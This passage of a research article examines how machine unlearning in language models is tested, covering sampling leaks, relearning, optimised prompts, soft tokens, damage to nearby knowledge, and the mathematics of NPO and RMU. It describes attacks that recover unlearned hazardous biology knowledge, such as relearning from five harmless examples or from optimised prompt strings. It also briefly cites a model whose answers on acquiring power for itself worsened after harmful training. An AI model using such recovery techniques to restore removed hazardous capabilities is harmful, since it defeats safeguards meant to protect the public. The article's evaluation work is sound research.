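where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no leak. With four leaks in 200 answers, leak@10 comes out at about 0.19.

The team generated 200 answers to each question about 20 removed TOFU authors, using a Llama 3.2 model with one billion weights. A third model checked whether each answer implied the correct one. These are some of the results with randomness set high:

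| Model | leak@1 | leak@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 0.288 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the 20 authors | 0.169 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 |

The NPO model leaks about one answer in five on the first try and about three quarters of the facts within 128 tries. But the model retrained without these facts also gets 62% of them within 128 tries, because many of the answers are things like a genre or a profession, which enough varied guesses will hit. Another of the paper's tests asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. A model retrained without the news story produced the right answer, 669, at least once in 64 tries.

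An average leak rate also doesn't show how much the questions differ. If every question leaked in 20.6% of NPO's answers, at least one of eight answers to a question would leak 84% of the time. The measured figure was 48%, so some questions must leak far more often than others. For a privacy request, the question that leaks most often may matter more than the average.

Reisizadeh and colleagues developed RULE, which repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and adds any leaks to the forget set. They count its near-zero score as a success, and it may be one for an operator whose model must never output a certain phone number. But the score doesn't match the reference model's. The unlearned model gives the right answer far less often than a model that knows nothing and guesses, so it must have learned to avoid the right answer.

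Testers should use the same randomness settings as the deployed system. On the TOFU benchmark, leakage hardly grew as more answers were sampled when the model could choose only among its most probable tokens, but grew quickly when it could choose any token.

### Internal signals

Anyone with access to a model's weights can examine its *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes an input. Xu, Liu and colleagues did this in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) for six unlearning methods on two open models with about six and seven billion weights. They used centred kernel alignment, among other measures, to test whether a layer still treats the same inputs as similar to one another. If it does, the layer's internal arrangement has survived, even if the model's answers have changed.

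They found cases where models behaved alike but differed internally. In one experiment, a model initially predicted 78.9% of the forget set's tokens correctly, then went through 100 removal requests by gradient ascent. With a small step size, accuracy fell to 9.1%, but a short round of further training brought it back to 80.0%. With a step size six times larger, accuracy fell to zero and recovered only to 2.1%. Across the experiments, the models' internal arrangement was largely intact when performance recovered and had shifted substantially when it didn't.

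The removal lasted, but the large steps had wrecked the model. Accuracy on the retain set also fell from 65.5% to zero and recovered only to 1.8%. Xu and colleagues therefore use the term "irreversible forgetting" only for permanent loss that is limited to the forget set.

Inspecting a model's internals can reveal signs that knowledge is hidden rather than gone. For example, small changes near the output layer can ruin a model's answers while leaving its earlier layers almost unchanged. But a score of overall similarity to the original model can't show whether a particular fact remains. A model retrained without data on two invented authors would probably also look much like the original inside, since nearly everything else it learned would be the same.

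### A little further training

A *relearning test* trains the unlearned model a little further and checks whether the removed knowledge returns faster than a model could learn it from scratch. Because the test changes the weights, it can recover knowledge that no question brings out. Feng and colleagues describe it as an upper bound on what other adversarial tests can recover.

The content of the extra training is critical, because a model trained on the forget set itself, as some of Xu and colleagues' models were, may simply learn the material again. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, therefore kept the answers out of the extra training data. In one example, they had a model unlearn an invented author with two well-known books, *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. Asked to complete the pair, the unlearned model made up a title. They then trained it on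 questions and answers that mentioned only *Promise by the Seine*, and it produced *Le Petit Sultan* again.

Hu and colleagues recovered more than 70% of such missing names when the original unlearning had been light, both on TOFU and in a similar experiment with Harry Potter. Longer unlearning made recovery harder. More relearning didn't always help, and on TOFU success fell after about 40 training steps. A tester who checks only at the end of relearning can therefore miss an earlier recovery.

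The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues (2024) on a model that had unlearned the biology part with RMU. Its accuracy had dropped from 64.4% to 29.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Further training on just five harmless examples from the retain set raised its accuracy to 62.4%, reversing 94% of the drop.

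Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that the form of the sentences in the training data affects relearning more than their subject does. They had a model unlearn ten TOFU authors, trained it further on one of two sets, and then asked it for the authors' full names. One set contained other facts about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in the same sentence pattern, but about different authors whom the model was supposed to remember.

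To measure likeness of form, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits ÷ length of the longer sentence)

The same-pattern set scored 0.45 against the target questions, and the same-author set scored 0.23. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same-pattern set restored the names within a few updates, while training on the same-author set restored none. The same-pattern set was also more effective with the experiment's two other unlearning methods.

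The answers all start with nearly the same words, "The full name of the author is", and differ only at the end. Unlearning by gradient ascent had lowered the probability of this shared opening more than that of the names themselves, so once further training had restored the opening, the model produced the names again.

An earlier benchmark study concluded that how much knowledge returned depended mainly on the subject of the retraining data, but its datasets differed in size, so the larger ones got more training steps. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the best result during training, most of the difference disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, "lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about Harry Potter did. A relearning test that uses only data on the removed subject could therefore pass a model that would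 reveal the removed knowledge after training on unrelated text.

The finding also suggests a remedy. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the forget set in many sentence patterns before unlearning, so the shared opening no longer absorbed most of the change. After 50 unlearning steps, none of the names returned during relearning.

### The test may supply the answer

All of this evidence has a weakness, because a tester who works on a model until it gives the right answer may have supplied that answer. Feng and colleagues, three of whom also helped create TOFU, argue this in detail.

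They first test the assumption that training on one set of TOFU authors can't teach a model about the others. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 authors, then trained Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on questions about other authors rose significantly. Since those authors are invented and the model had not been trained on them, it must have learned regularities that run through the whole benchmark. A language model wrote the biographies, which may be why they have so much in common. When an unlearned model improves on the forget set after training on the retain set, some of the improvement may come from these regularities.

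A prompt can carry information too. Łucki and colleagues had also used a program to search for a string of 100 tokens that, placed before each WMDP biology question, would bring back the unlearned answers. It raised accuracy to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues estimated how much information those answers contain. Choosing one of four options takes two bits, and the test has just under 1,300 questions, so the correct answers amount to about

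1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, and picking one of them takes about 15 bits. The string could therefore hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

In principle, the string could have held all the answers that the model got right. It would have needed even less room than this estimate suggests, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. Taking that into account, the minimum needed for 55% accuracy is only about 380 bits, by a standard formula from information theory.

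There was room for the answers, but that doesn't mean they were there. The search program worked with fewer than ten questions, so it couldn't directly write in the other 1,290 answers. But it could have done so indirectly, because it also pushed the unlearned model's internal signals towards those of the original model, which contained them.

To see whether a prompt could do this in practice, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology test until it had memorised it. They used that model and seven questions to search for a string, then put the string in front of the test questions for an ordinary copy without the extra training. The ordinary copy's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. This copy had not been through unlearning, so it had no suppressed knowledge for the string to release. The string may have carried answers across, or it may only have made the model better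 at multiple choice. Either way, a similar rise in an unlearned model isn't good evidence that the knowledge is still there.

The answer may also depend on the format of the test. With an optimised string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when the testers looked only at which letter it preferred, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. Depending on which score they reported, a tester could conclude that the knowledge was only hidden or that it had gone. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting results in several formats and setting an "injection budget", a limit on how much information a test may add.

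The objection applies much less to the result from five harmless examples than to results from optimised prompts or longer relearning runs. The rise from 29.9% to 62.4% on WMDP means about 400 more correct answers, and five harmless examples can't contain them. The examples could have restored the model's ability to handle such questions, but it would still have needed the knowledge to get them right. Feng and colleagues also take the result as a sign of weak unlearning.

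Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found that soft tokens fail completely as a test of whether knowledge remains after unlearning. A *soft token* is a list of numbers fed into the model in place of a word. It doesn't have to correspond to any real word, so a program can adjust it freely until the model produces a chosen text. Earlier researchers had used soft tokens to extract unlearned facts and concluded that the facts were still in the model.

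Chen and colleagues counted the soft tokens needed to extract TOFU answers from Llama 2. A model that had learned the TOFU authors needed 2.95 on average, models that had unlearned them by seven methods needed between 3.06 and 3.40, and a model that had never seen TOFU needed 3.07. None of the differences was statistically significant. They then tried strings of random characters, which no model could have memorised. A single soft token could make a model output 150 of these characters, more than any text in TOFU contains, and ten could make it output over 400. The technique can make a model output practically anything, so extracting a text this way doesn't show that the model knew it.

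### A model that never learned it

What exposed the problem with soft tokens was the model that had never seen TOFU. The same control can separate residue from teaching and guessing in any of these tests. A tester runs the identical procedure on three models: the original, the unlearned one and one that never learned the material. Then

share remaining = (unlearned − never exposed) ÷ (original − never exposed)

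where each term is a model's score at the end of the test. A result of 0 means that the unlearned model does no better than ignorance, and 1 means that unlearning achieved nothing. For NPO in the repeated-sampling experiment, the share is 31% with one answer and 47% with 128. RULE's is negative, because it scores below the model that never learned the facts. For soft tokens, the original and the never-exposed model need about the same number, so the bottom of the fraction is practically zero and the test can't measure anything.

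This also shows how much the Microsoft and Amherst result depends on a figure the study lacks, the score of a model never trained on the two authors. NPO allowed 72.8% recovery, against 87.5% with no unlearning. If such a model scored 10% on the same questions with the same judge, 81% of the removable knowledge would remain after NPO, but if it scored 70%, only 16% would.

In a relearning test, the control must be trained on the same extra data for the same number of steps. In the shop's example, the reference model barely changed after further training, so the false rule that came back in the repaired model must have been there all along. If the reference model had started giving the false rule just as often, the new transcripts would have been the more likely source. If the tester reports the best result at any step, they must do the same for the control, because the highest of many noisy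 readings will be too high for any model.

For facts added by fine-tuning, a never-exposed control model is easy to make. For an agent's written memory, the equivalent control is a copy of the agent that never received the record. The control is harder to make for hazardous biology, because a model learns it from a vast body of general text, and a never-exposed version would have to be trained from scratch on filtered data. Even TOFU's control is less reliable than it was. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee that models released after TOFU weren't trained on it. Llama 3.2 came out later in the same year, so the "never exposed" models in recent experiments may have been trained on text about TOFU's invented authors.

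When no such model exists, an operator can at least test the unlearning method. The shop could invent two similar sets of policies, train its model on one, unlearn that set, and then run the relearning test for both, using data that contains neither. If the model recovers only the set it was trained on, the method hides knowledge instead of removing it, and the shop would have reason to distrust it on the real rule. A good result wouldn't prove that the real rule had gone, because the model may have learned that rule from more sources and in more forms.

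## Which losses count as damage, and how are they measured?

Even when a removal leaves no trace of its target, it may also remove other knowledge and skills. Evaluators must decide which of these losses count as damage before they can measure it. The hardest cases are general skills that the model learned from the forget set.

### Skills that came from the forget set

Yoon and colleagues call such a skill a *derived capability*, meaning an ability that plausibly came from training on the forget set and reaches beyond the examples in it. Suppose a company trains its model on worked mathematical solutions written by a competitor's model, which the competitor's terms forbid, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. The competitor finds out and demands that the company unlearn the solutions. If the company trained the model to refuse those particular problems, the model could pass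 a test that used only those problems, but it would keep the general improvement in mathematics it got from the solutions.

Yoon and colleagues argue that the improvement must also be removed, except for any part of it that a model retrained without the solutions would also have. They admit that this can be uncomfortable, since the forget set may have contributed a lot of useful ability. To test for any remaining improvement, they recommend new problems outside the forget set. A high score on these problems can mean that unlearning was incomplete, even though they look like an ordinary check of the model's usefulness.

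In this invented example, two repaired models take the same three tests (scores out of 100):

| Test | Original | Retrained without the solutions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the forget set | 95 | 62 | 5 | 61 |
| New mathematics problems | 80 | 60 | 79 | 61 |
| Chemistry questions | 75 | 75 | 74 | 66 |

Compared with the original, model A looks excellent. It refuses the forbidden problems and has kept everything else, while model B has lost 19 points in mathematics and nine in chemistry. Compared with the retrained model, B's mathematics is almost exactly right and A has 19 points too many. Only B's loss in chemistry is damage by both yardsticks. The two are related by

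original − repaired = (original − retrained) + (retrained − repaired)

The first bracket is what the deletion ought to cost. The second is damage if it is positive and residue if it is negative.

Some people think a model only needs to avoid revealing the material, since exposure is the main risk in many products. Yoon and colleagues accept this for an operator who only wants to control outputs, but it doesn't help the competitor in the example, who objects that the company profited from the competitor's data. They respond to the objection that retraining costs too much by saying that a goal can be well defined even if it is out of reach, and that a company can use a substitute or make a more modest claim.

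A more serious objection is that the retrained model may not be what people want. With some of its evidence gone, it may make up plausible answers, or it may still give the answer it was meant to forget because the same fact appears elsewhere in the permitted data. Yoon and colleagues reply that this is what deleting the data does, and that anyone who wants the model not to answer in either case is asking for a policy in addition to deletion.

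That reply works for deletions, but much unlearning starts without a list of documents to remove. A safety team that wants a model to know less about bombs has to decide for itself what to remove, and Yoon and colleagues ask whether unlearning should block only step-by-step instructions or related chemistry as well. That team should measure damage against the original model's performance on whatever it decided to keep. The baseline should therefore depend on the reason for the removal. If somebody has a right to have their data taken out, the operator should compare with a model retrained without that data, and otherwise with the original.

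Nearly all published measurements of damage compare the model after removal with the original, so they include losses that retraining would also have caused. Some loss may also be unavoidable. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that models can rebuild a removed ability from harmless knowledge, so removing the ability completely would require removing some of that knowledge too.

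### Broad exams and boundary knowledge

Researchers usually test for damage with a broad exam such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of school, university and professional subjects. Few of its questions are closely related to any particular forget set. If 2% of them are, and accuracy on those falls by 50 percentage points, the overall score falls by one point.

*Boundary knowledge* is harmless knowledge that is close in subject to the forget set, such as how vaccines work when the forget set is about weaponising viruses. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) added questions on boundary knowledge to WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and called the result WMDP++. They used GPT-5.2 to sort the hazardous questions into 25 categories for biology and 25 for computer security, then to write four safe questions per category in the same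 technical style, for a total of 100 in each field. They also tried three attacks on each unlearned model and recorded whichever recovered the largest number of hazardous answers.

These are the biology results for Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. ELM trains a model to answer like a novice in the subject, and OrthoGrad removes the part of each unlearning step that would interfere with the retain set. All figures are percentages, and guessing would score about 25.

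| Method | Hazardous, asked directly | Hazardous, best attack | MMLU | School and college biology | Boundary biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.9 | – | 58.7 | 72.0 | 98 |
| RMU | 31.7 | 36.4 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 47 |
| ELM | 26.6 | 54.1 | 52.8 | 46.3 | 28 |
| NPO | 25.3 | 51.7 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 26 |
| SimNPO | 45.6 | 41.4 | 47.4 | 60.1 | 67 |
| OrthoGrad | 30.7 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 57.7 | 36 |

RMU lowered the model's score by one point on MMLU and three in school and college biology, but by 51 points on the boundary questions. An operator who had checked only MMLU would have concluded that the removal did almost no damage. NPO lowered the score by 16 points on MMLU and 35 in school and college biology, so the same check would have revealed its damage.

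The boundary questions also have weaknesses. A human expert checked the security questions, but only language models checked the biology ones. With 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for RMU's 47% runs from about 37% to 57%. This is enough to show a drop of 51 points, but not to rank methods that score within a few points of each other. Oddly, Zephyr scored 98% on questions meant to be at doctoral level but only 72% on school and college biology. Perhaps the boundary questions were easier than intended, or their wording gave the answers away.

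Some of the lost knowledge was still there. When Diamant and colleagues put a few other boundary questions and their answers before each test question, the ELM version of Zephyr rose from 28% to 93%. The other four versions fell to 25%, including SimNPO's, which had scored 67%. A model that always chose the same letter would score exactly 25% if the correct answers were spread evenly. So the models may have lost some of their ability to answer multiple-choice questions, and lower scores may partly reflect that. This doesn't help a user who asks a plain question and gets a useless answer, but the operator might find the damage easier to repair.

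### Does resistance to attack cost boundary knowledge?

RMU resisted the attacks best on both models and in both fields. But on one of the models, Llama 3 8B, its boundary scores were 26% in biology and 25% in security, no better than guessing. This looks like a trade-off in which a model becomes harder to attack only by losing nearby knowledge.

The rest of the results don't bear that out. A rank correlation compares two orderings of the same things, from +1 if they are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. These are the rank correlations with boundary accuracy across the five methods, calculated from the published scores:

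| Model and field | Hazardous accuracy under the best attack | Hazardous accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, biology | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Zephyr, biology | −0.8 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3, security | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Zephyr, security | −0.1 | +1.0 |

The signs in the first column are mixed, but they would all be positive if resistance generally reduced boundary knowledge. With only five methods, a correlation of 0.9 or stronger, positive or negative, occurs by chance one time in 12.

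The second column is much more consistent. Methods that further lowered the model's score on direct hazardous questions also removed more boundary knowledge, but they didn't reliably make the model harder to attack. The two scores may fall together because both come from multiple-choice questions, and a model that had become worse at that format would do badly on both. Whatever the reason, an operator who chooses the method with the lowest score on direct questions is likely to choose one that does a lot of damage to boundary knowledge.

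### How far the damage spreads

Rinberg and colleagues measured damage at many distances from the target. They took 584 topics from the WMDP biology questions, found up to 1,000 neighbouring Wikipedia articles for each, and had a language model write questions from the articles. This produced 352,961 questions. For each distance x they then calculated

damage at x = average of (original accuracy − unlearned accuracy) over topics at distance x

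The distances are rough because they depend on how similar the articles' text is. For example, the nearest neighbour of Agent Orange, the herbicide, was an album of the same name.

Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3. Damage was greatest close to the target and shrank with distance for nearly all methods, though two did severe damage at every distance. But accuracy fell much less on even the closest neighbours than on the WMDP questions, which is hard to reconcile with the collapse in WMDP++. The difference may be due to question style, because GPT-5.2 was told to imitate the WMDP questions when it wrote those for WMDP++, whereas the Wikipedia questions only share their subject. Rinberg and colleagues suspect that current methods suppress particular phrasings more than the ideas behind them. If so, some of the boundary loss in WMDP++ comes from the imitation.

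They also found that RMU and ELM each produced nearly the same curve on every model they tried, and concluded that the method determines the pattern of damage. But in WMDP++, Zephyr still answered 47% of boundary biology questions correctly after RMU, while Llama 3 answered 26%. Diamant and colleagues used published RMU weights for Zephyr but chose their own settings for Llama 3. The settings may therefore matter as much as the method, so an operator can't simply look up the damage in somebody else's results.

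In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) searched for failures in each unlearned model instead of relying on questions fixed in advance. They define a *knowledge hole* as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned one answers badly, and that the forget set doesn't answer. First they wrote harmless questions around key words in the forget set, so a text about mixing explosives might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in a kitchen. Then they trained another language model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. In one set of results, the unlearned model's answers got the lowest possible mark on 75.2% of the key-word questions and 98.7% of the questions written by the trained model, usually because the answers were gibberish or unfinished.

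The search kept only questions that had already failed badly, so the 98.7% does not measure how often users would see failures. It does show that holes exist far from the forget set, where testers would be unlikely to look. When Ko and colleagues added these holes to the retain set and repeated the unlearning, new ones appeared.

Similarity of subject is also an unreliable guide to what is damaged when personal data is removed. According to *PrivUn* (2026), the damage from removing one person's details doesn't follow obvious relationships such as who knows whom, so testing the model on that person's colleagues could miss it.

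None of these benchmarks tests the model on requests from the other parts of a working system. Suppose the shop's model also sorts incoming emails and writes a short form that the warehouse software reads. Neither task is closely related to express replacements. But if the removal makes the model leave one field of the form blank, parcels stop going out, even if the model has lost no other knowledge. The shop can guard against this by listing every program that calls the model, sampling the requests each one made last month, and checking that the program can still use the model's replies after the removal. If an agent's memory is being repaired, the list should include tasks that rely on its harmless notes.

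### Predicting the damage

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PREUNLEARN*, tried to predict the damage from unlearning before carrying it out. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately from two open models, using three methods, and tested every resulting model on its forget set, on other passages about the same subject and on the other nine subjects.

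Their main measure was *perplexity*, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For one model and method (Llama 3.1 and gradient ascent) they also set a multiple-choice quiz on the passages:

| Passages | Perplexity multiplied by | Quiz before | Quiz after |
|---|---|---|---|
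| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same subject | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other subjects | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Damage declined with distance from the target but never reached zero. The model lost nearly a third as many quiz points on passages about unrelated subjects as it did on the target. The quiz also shows that perplexity is a poor measure of usable knowledge, since the model became five times worse at predicting the forget set yet still answered more than half of the questions on it. The other two methods, NPO and UNDIAL, raised perplexity on the forget set by only 5% to 65%.

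Su and colleagues then trained statistical models to predict

ρ = log(rise in perplexity on the tested passages) ÷ log(rise in perplexity on the forget set)

where each rise is the perplexity after the removal divided by the perplexity before it. A ρ of 0 means no damage, and 1 means that the tested passages suffered as much as the target. The averages in the table correspond to about 0.78 for the same subject and 0.52 for the others.

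The predictors used 80 features of the passages, such as length and vocabulary, and nothing from the unlearned model. The most predictive single feature was the distance between the forget set and the tested passages. The further apart they were, the less damage the removal did. To measure this distance, a separate program turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings, and the average of these lists gives each set a position. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern using the network's own internal signals, and uses it to give the nearest retained examples more weight during unlearning. Long and uniform forget sets also did more damage.

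On a subject the predictors had never encountered, the best of the three types of predictor explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in ρ, depending on the model and method. But an operator wouldn't know beforehand which type would be best, and for gradient ascent on Qwen 2.5, one type explained 75% of the variation and another only 26%. Su and colleagues also report rank correlations between predicted and actual damage of up to 0.93, but a second table gives 0.54 to 0.59 for Llama 3.1 under what should be the same procedure. If the lower figures are right, predictions could help an operator decide what to test first but couldn't replace testing.

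Each predictor also had to learn from 90 trial removals on one model with one method. A team with a single false rule to remove won't run that many trials. It could still measure distances and start its checks with whatever lies nearest the rule, because position alone gave rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.60.

The features don't include how well the model knows the forget set before unlearning. *Confess What You Know* found that trying to unlearn what a model doesn't know damages what it does know. Operators could therefore test the model on each item first and leave out any it doesn't know, although failing a direct question doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent.

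### When a drop is only noise

In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, Tang and Khanna (2026) compared two unlearned versions of a small Llama model, one with an extra training step they had designed. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the version with the extra step solved 41.5% and the other 45.1%. The difference is six problems, which may be too few to show that the extra step damaged the model's coding ability.

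The *standard error* of a score is the typical size of its error from chance. If a model solves a share p of N problems, then

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ N)

This gives a standard error of about 3.9 points for each version's score. The standard error of the difference between two separate scores is √(3.9² + 3.9²), or about 5.5 points. The drop was only 0.67 standard errors, and chance often produces a drop that size. On a similar test about three times as large, the difference was 0.6 points.

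A tester can detect smaller losses with the same 164 problems. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates how large a difference between two typical models must be to count as significant at the usual 5% level. The threshold is 11 points if the tester compares only the two overall scores. It falls to eight if they compare the models problem by problem, because a hard problem is hard for both and no longer adds noise. If they also average many attempts at each problem, it falls to between two and four.

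The airline experiments described earlier led to the opposite advice on repetition, because an agent usually got the same result each time it repeated a task. Repetition removes only the noise from a model answering the same question differently. Wang finds that this is usually the larger part of the noise when comparing language models question by question, but a tester can check by running the unchanged model a few times. New wordings of an old question don't count as new questions either, since a model that fails one will tend to fail the others.

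A test that finds no significant drop may have been too small to detect one. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends stating the smallest change that a test would detect four times out of five, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the programming problems, this change is about 15 points when only overall scores are compared, so the test would miss a real loss of ten points more than half the time.

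Averages can also hide damage. In a preliminary experiment, Kaplan trained a model on subtly harmful medical advice and tested seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score didn't change, although the model's rate of acceptable answers fell by about 18 points on questions about acquiring resources and power for itself. The measured loss can depend on the model's settings too. After training on data that was three-quarters harmful, a model dropped one point on such questions when it reasoned before answering and 30 points when its reasoning was switched off. These changes came from harmful training, not unlearning, but they are a good reason to score each kind of task separately and in every setting that the system uses.

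### Choosing the probes and the tolerance in advance

Choosing the tests after seeing the results can make almost any removal look harmless, so the shop should write down its standard of comparison, probe set and tolerances beforehand. The transcripts that taught its model the false rule may also have taught it to write friendlier replies. Nobody has demanded that the shop delete the transcripts, so it can count a loss of friendliness as damage and compare the repaired model with the original. If a customer had demanded the deletion of their own transcripts, the shop would need to compare the repaired model with one fine-tuned without them.

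The probe set could have four groups, scored separately: other rules about returns and damaged goods, the rest of the shop's policies, real requests from the other programs, and general conversation. The shop should hide some probes from the engineers who tune the removal. Otherwise the engineers may protect the answers they know will be tested and damage others, as happened when Ko and colleagues patched the holes they knew about.

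The tolerance for each group should depend on how much harm a mistake does. A wrong refund matters more than a dull greeting. The repaired model passes only if there is evidence that its loss is below the tolerance, which is a stricter test than finding no significant drop. Kaplan does this with a 90% confidence interval, and here the upper end of the interval for the loss must be below the tolerance.

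The tolerance determines how many questions the shop needs. Let t be the tolerance and f the share of questions on which the unchanged model switches between right and wrong from one run to the next. For an undamaged model to pass four times out of five, the shop needs roughly

N = f × (2.49 ÷ t)²

With f at 10%, this gives:

| Tolerance | Questions needed in the group |
|---|---|
| 8 points | about 100 |
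| 5 points | about 250 |
| 3 points | about 690 |
| 1 point | about 6,200 |

A set of 100 boundary questions can therefore rule out a loss of more than about eight points, but it can't show that almost nothing has changed. Each extra group also makes the test harder to pass. If an undamaged model has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent groups, it will pass all four only 41% of the time. The shop can ask more questions, or allow larger losses where they matter less. For the warehouse form, where one blank field stops a parcel, the shop would do better to check every form automatically than to rely on a sample.

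## Why is it hard to cut one thing out of a trained network?

Removing one thing from a network tends to damage others for two reasons. The network uses the same weights for many abilities, so changing them to remove one affects the rest. Later training also builds on earlier training, so a useful skill may depend on the thing being removed.

Chang and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons (the small units that make up a network's layers) that seemed responsible for particular texts a model had memorised. They found largely the same neurons for different texts, which *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) cites as an example of sharing. Switching off the neurons for one phone number could therefore disturb many other memories.

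### A model with two weights

Later training can depend on earlier training even in a model with only two weights, a and b, whose output is a × b. Both start at 1. A bad update moves a from 1 to 2. Later the team trains a useful skill that needs an output of 6, and this training sets b to 3, because 2 × 3 = 6.

The team then discovers the bad update and restores a to 1. The output falls to 3, so the later skill breaks even though b hasn't changed. Anyone who knows that the target was 6 can also divide it by b, which is still 3, to recover the value of 2 that the bad update gave a. If the team had retrained without the bad update, b would have been 6, so a correct removal has to change b as well, even though the bad update never changed it.

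The same point holds for a network of any size. Let w₀ be the weights before the bad update, Δ₁ the change that the update made, and Δ₂(w) the change that later training makes when it starts from weights w. Then

final weights = w₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂(w₀ + Δ₁)

after subtracting the update = w₀ + Δ₂(w₀ + Δ₁)

after retraining without it = w₀ + Δ₂(w₀)

Subtracting the bad update leaves an error of Δ₂(w₀ + Δ₁) − Δ₂(w₀). In the two-weight model, later training added 2 to b but would have added 5 without the bad update, so after subtraction b is 3 too low.

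Subtracting an update is exact only if later training would have made the same change without the update. That is true if no training followed the update, or if later training involved only weights and outputs that the update couldn't affect. Subtraction can fail even if the two weights are added instead of multiplied. If the output were a + b and the update had raised a from 1 to 2, later training would set b to 4 to reach 6, and restoring a to 1 would give 5.

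Thudi and colleagues describe a method called Amnesiac Machine Learning, which records how each training batch changed the weights and, on request, subtracts the changes from batches that contained the unwanted data. They point out that this doesn't remove the data's influence on later updates to the weights.

### The same weights can need different repairs

Suppose the two-weight model had a different history. The correct output was 3, so the team first trained b to 3 while a was still 1. The bad update came last, moving a to 2 and raising the output to 6. The final weights are again 2 and 3, but this time restoring a to 1 is right. An unlearning method that uses only the final weights and the bad data can't distinguish the two histories, so it can't be right in both cases.

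Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, prove a related result about gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the forget set. Suppose two models have a single weight each, θ and θ′, and have learned the same data in different orders. The forget set is one example whose correct answer is y, and the error is (θ − y)². A step of gradient ascent gives

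new θ = θ + 2η(θ − y)

and the same for θ′. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that each step multiplies the gap between the models by 1 + 2η. With η at 0.05, the gap grows by 10% per step and is about 117 times as wide after 50 steps. Yu and colleagues prove that the predictions of linear models with many weights also move apart exponentially, so two such models can't both stay close to one retrained model.

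The theorem assumes a single reference model for both orders. If each model had its own reference, retrained in that model's order, the theorem would not rule out matching both references. But the two histories above show that a method using only the forget set would still lack the information it needs.

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned each of five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on the same four datasets in four different orders, placing a safety dataset first, second, third or last. They then tried to make the models unlearn the safety dataset, which had taught them to refuse certain requests. On the eight-billion-weight Llama, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 if the model had learned to refuse in the first stage, but by only 2.9 if it had learned this in the last. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method, the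 drop was smallest when the safety dataset came last.

Gradient ascent was therefore slowest when only the last stage had to be undone, which is the easiest case for a rollback. The results don't cover methods that also use the retain set, or training that prepares for later removals.

### What the common methods change

A language model's error on an example is −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct answer. Gradient ascent on the forget set therefore does this:

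minimise the average of log p over the forget set

Since log p has no lower limit, the method never finishes. It goes on pushing after the answer has become wildly improbable, and continues to change weights that other abilities need. A common remedy, which Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, call gradient difference, is to minimise

(error on the retain set) − (error on the forget set)

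Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as it takes effect. With p₀ as the probability that the original model gave to the same answer, it does this:

minimise the average of (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) over the forget set

The parameter β controls how soon the method's steps shrink. Each step is a gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β ÷ (1 + r^β), where r = p/p₀ is the answer's current probability divided by its starting probability. The multiplier starts at 1. With β at 0.1, it has fallen to 0.18 by the time the answer is ten billion times less likely. A 20-token answer reaches that point when each token becomes about three times less likely.

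Representation misdirection (RMU) works inside the network. Let h(x) be the activations at a chosen layer when the model reads text x, and h₀(x) the activations of the original model. RMU picks a random direction u and does this:

minimise the average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α × the average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

The first term pushes the signals for forbidden text towards a meaningless point, at a distance set by c, so later layers receive nonsense whenever the forbidden topic comes up. The second term keeps the signals for other text where they were, and α sets the weight of this term.

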